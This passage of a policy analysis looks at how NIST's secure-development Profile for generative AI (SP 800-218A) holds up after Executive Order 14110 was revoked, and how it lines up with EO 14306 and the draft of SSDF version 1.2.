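The Profile gives EO 14110 as the reason it was written, but it cites the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) as NIST's legal authority. FISMA makes NIST responsible for information security standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements for federal systems. Revoking the order left that authority in place because a president cannot repeal a law without Congress. NIST could have published the same advice without any order, and it did not need a new one to keep the Profile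 available.

However, FISMA does not stop NIST from replacing or withdrawing the Profile at any time. The statute is why revoking the order did not end the Profile, but the Profile is still available because NIST has not chosen to remove it.

Booth and colleagues wrote the draft of SSDF version 1.2 in response to EO 14306, but they cite FISMA as their authority, in the same words as the Profile. NIST could therefore keep that version too if a later president revoked EO 14306.

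### References to the revoked order

NIST removed EO 14110 from its web page about the framework but left it in the Profile. In January 2025, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page described the Profile as supporting EO 14110, listed the order among the relevant laws and regulations, and credited the January 2024 workshop to it. By April 2026, NIST had deleted these references and the paragraph about the workshop, but still described the Profile as finalized. In March 2026, the only order tagged in NIST's publication list was EO 14028, the 2021 cybersecurity order.

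The Profile still describes AI model producers as developing models "as defined in EO 14110", but its glossary reproduces the order's definitions. Seven of the nine entries come from the revoked order, including "artificial intelligence", "model weight" and the full definition of "dual-use foundation model". A company can therefore still work out whether the Profile is meant for it without consulting the order.

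The definitions will now stay the same until NIST changes them, though. The minimum size for a dual-use foundation model is still the one the White House chose in 2023, so smaller models will fall outside the definition even if they become capable enough to pose the same risks. This matters little in practice for a company that develops generative AI, because the Profile covers generative models of any size.

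EO 14110 also helped set the Profile's scope. SP 800-218A says it leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems to be consistent with SSDF 1.1 and the order. Now that the order has been revoked, NIST has one less reason to keep that limit if it revises the Profile.

### What Executive Order 14306 asked for

President Trump signed EO 14306 on 6 June 2025. The text in the Federal Register (2025) names SP 800-218, the general framework, but never SP 800-218A. It gave NIST four tasks related to software security:

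| Deadline | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Set up a consortium with industry to develop guidance that demonstrates how to apply the SSDF | NIST set up the consortium and released a first draft, SP 1800-44, at the end of July |
| 2 September 2025 | Add advice on deploying patches and updates to SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls | NIST issued release 5.2.0 on 27 August |
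| 1 December 2025 | Publish a preliminary update of the SSDF | NIST published the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December |
| Within 120 days of the preliminary update | Publish the final version | NIST had not listed one by mid-April 2026 |

The consortium works through NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds demonstrations with technology companies. SP 1800-44 covers DevSecOps, which means building security checks into how a team writes, releases and runs software. NIST had already announced a final project description on DevSecOps in November 2022. A worked demonstration could supply some of the practical instruction that critics found lacking in the Profile. But the president asked for guidance based on the SSDF, so the consortium does not have to demonstrate the AI tasks.

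EO 14306 deals with AI in a separate section. It gave the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing systems for tracking and reporting software flaws. NIST's only task in that section was to help make existing datasets for cyber defense research available to academics. The order included no new instructions on how companies should develop AI models securely.

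Another provision could eventually affect the Profile. It gave NIST, CISA and the White House budget office a year to start a pilot program for machine-readable versions of their cybersecurity policies and guidance. OpenPolicy had asked for something similar in its comments on the draft Profile. The order does not specify which documents the pilot should include.

### The draft of SSDF 1.2

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2 is Available for Public Comment* (2025) presents the draft as an update on the secure and reliable development, delivery and improvement of software. The draft adds two practices:

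- **PO.6, continuous improvement.** Developers should update their development environments as new threats appear, look for tools and techniques that prevent errors, and improve how they respond to vulnerabilities. This includes returning to past decisions not to issue a fix.
- **PS.4, reliable updates.** Developers should test every release thoroughly, send updates out in stages, give customers a way to undo them, and keep the delivery system working even when it is overloaded.

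These add seven tasks, for a total of 49. Booth and colleagues also reworded two existing tasks and added ten examples to others, such as checking whether outside code libraries have changed owners.

The draft does not mention AI or list the Profile in its references. It includes none of the Profile's six additional tasks, and it does not adopt the Profile's rewording of five existing SSDF practices and tasks. For example, the Profile widened PS.1 from protecting code to protecting code and data, but the draft's PS.1 covers only code.

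NIST probably left AI out of version 1.2 to keep the framework general. The draft describes its practices as "not specific to particular technologies", and NIST created Community Profiles to hold advice that is specific. All three people responsible for the revision had worked on the Profile, so they can't have overlooked it. The omission is therefore weak evidence that NIST has lost interest in AI. Still, the draft could have pointed readers to the Profile in a sentence, because a developer who starts with version 1.2 would not learn from it that NIST has separate advice on AI models.

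At least one of the new examples is hard to apply to language models. Under PW.5.1, the draft suggests designing interfaces around well-structured input that software can easily validate, but a chatbot accepts ordinary language, which has no fixed structure. The Profile's advice for the same task suits chatbots better, because it recommends validating inputs "within the context of the AI model" and removing or cleaning up those with problems.

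Booth and colleagues asked reviewers for more examples and for views on the two new practices. They did not ask about AI, but they invited suggestions for other changes, which could include Sonar's call for mandatory verification.

In slides about the update, NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, 120 days after the draft was originally due. NIST released the draft 16 days late, which moved the order's deadline for the final version to 16 April. On 13 April, NIST's project page still listed version 1.1 as final, and the December draft was the newest item in a copy of its news list from that month. A company harmed by a delay could not enforce the deadline, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

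### Using the Profile with version 1.2

Under the standard notice in NIST's draft of version 1.2, current guidelines remain operative until NIST completes the new ones. Until then, a developer can keep using the Profile with version 1.1, as Booth and colleagues intended.

If NIST finalizes version 1.2 as drafted, most of the Profile will still line up with it. All 42 tasks from version 1.1 remain, under the same numbers. Three of the Profile's own tasks, PO.5.3, PS.1.2 and PS.1.3, have numbers that the draft leaves unused. The difficulties are in these places:

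| Item | In the Profile | In the 1.2 draft | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.3 | Check and track training data | A retired number. PW.3.1 redirects to PO.1.3, on outside suppliers | Name the document whenever citing the number |
| PW.2.1 | Have both an independent person and an automated process review the design | Either one is enough | Follow the Profile for AI models |
| PS.1 | Protect code and data | Protect code | Follow the Profile for AI models |
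| RV.1.2 | Look for undetected flaws in the code | Look in the code and in its common configurations, including the default one | Use the draft's broader task, and add the Profile's advice on scanning and auditing models |
| PO.6 and PS.4 | No AI advice or priority ratings | Seven new tasks | Decide how each task applies to its models and how important it is |

PS.4 in the 1.2 draft leaves developers with the most to work out. A company might sell customer service software built on a language model that it fine-tunes every month. The Profile recommends that the company retest the model after each round of training (PW.8.2.R2) and digitally sign the changes (PS.2.1.R2). Under the 1.2 draft, the company would also send the new model to a few customers and wait for their feedback before releasing it to the rest (PS.4.2).

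If the new model then leaks private data, the company needs both documents. The Profile recommends having criteria for when to return to an earlier model (RV.2.2.R2), and the draft recommends having a working mechanism for doing so (PS.4.3). One of the draft's examples suggests preventing unauthorized rollbacks to vulnerable versions. The company would need to apply this to its old models, or an attacker could restore one with a known weakness.

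The task is harder for a company that rents its model from another developer. PS.4 recommends that customers control updates where possible. For a rented model, this could mean the right to stay on one version until the company has tested the next. Neither document mentions that arrangement, so the company would have to negotiate it.

Some of the Profile's references are also out of date, which affects developers more than the revoked order does. The Profile identifies vulnerabilities by their numbers in version 1.1 of OWASP's top ten list, which OWASP has since reordered. For example, PS.1.3, on protecting model weights, cites item 10. That item was model theft in version 1.1, but in the 2025 edition it is "unbounded consumption", which covers excessive use of a model's computing resources. The Profile also relies on the first edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which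 NIST replaced in March 2025.

NIST could correct these problems in a short revision, but its project page lists no plans for one. In April 2026, the page listed future work on machine-readable references, open-source software and DevSecOps, the same list as in January 2025.

### How NIST's newer AI work relates to the Profile

Since 2025, NIST has focused most of its new AI security work on other projects, including the Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays, neither of which serves the same purpose as SP 800-218A.

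The Cyber AI Profile adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which helps an organization manage its overall security risks. The SSDF 1.2 draft states that the SSDF's practices may support that framework but "do not map to" it, and that different parties usually carry out the two. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system could follow the Cyber AI Profile, while the company that trained the model followed SP 800-218A.

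The overlays are closer to the Profile because they select controls from SP 800-53, and the SSDF links nearly all its tasks to that catalog. A developer who starts from a control on restricting access can find the matching SSDF task, PS.1.1, and then read the Profile's advice on applying that task to AI models. Developers can't find the Profile's six additional tasks this way, because those tasks aren't in the SSDF and the Profile gives no SP 800-53 references for them. They would have to find the matching controls themselves for some of the Profile's most important subjects, including model weights and training data.
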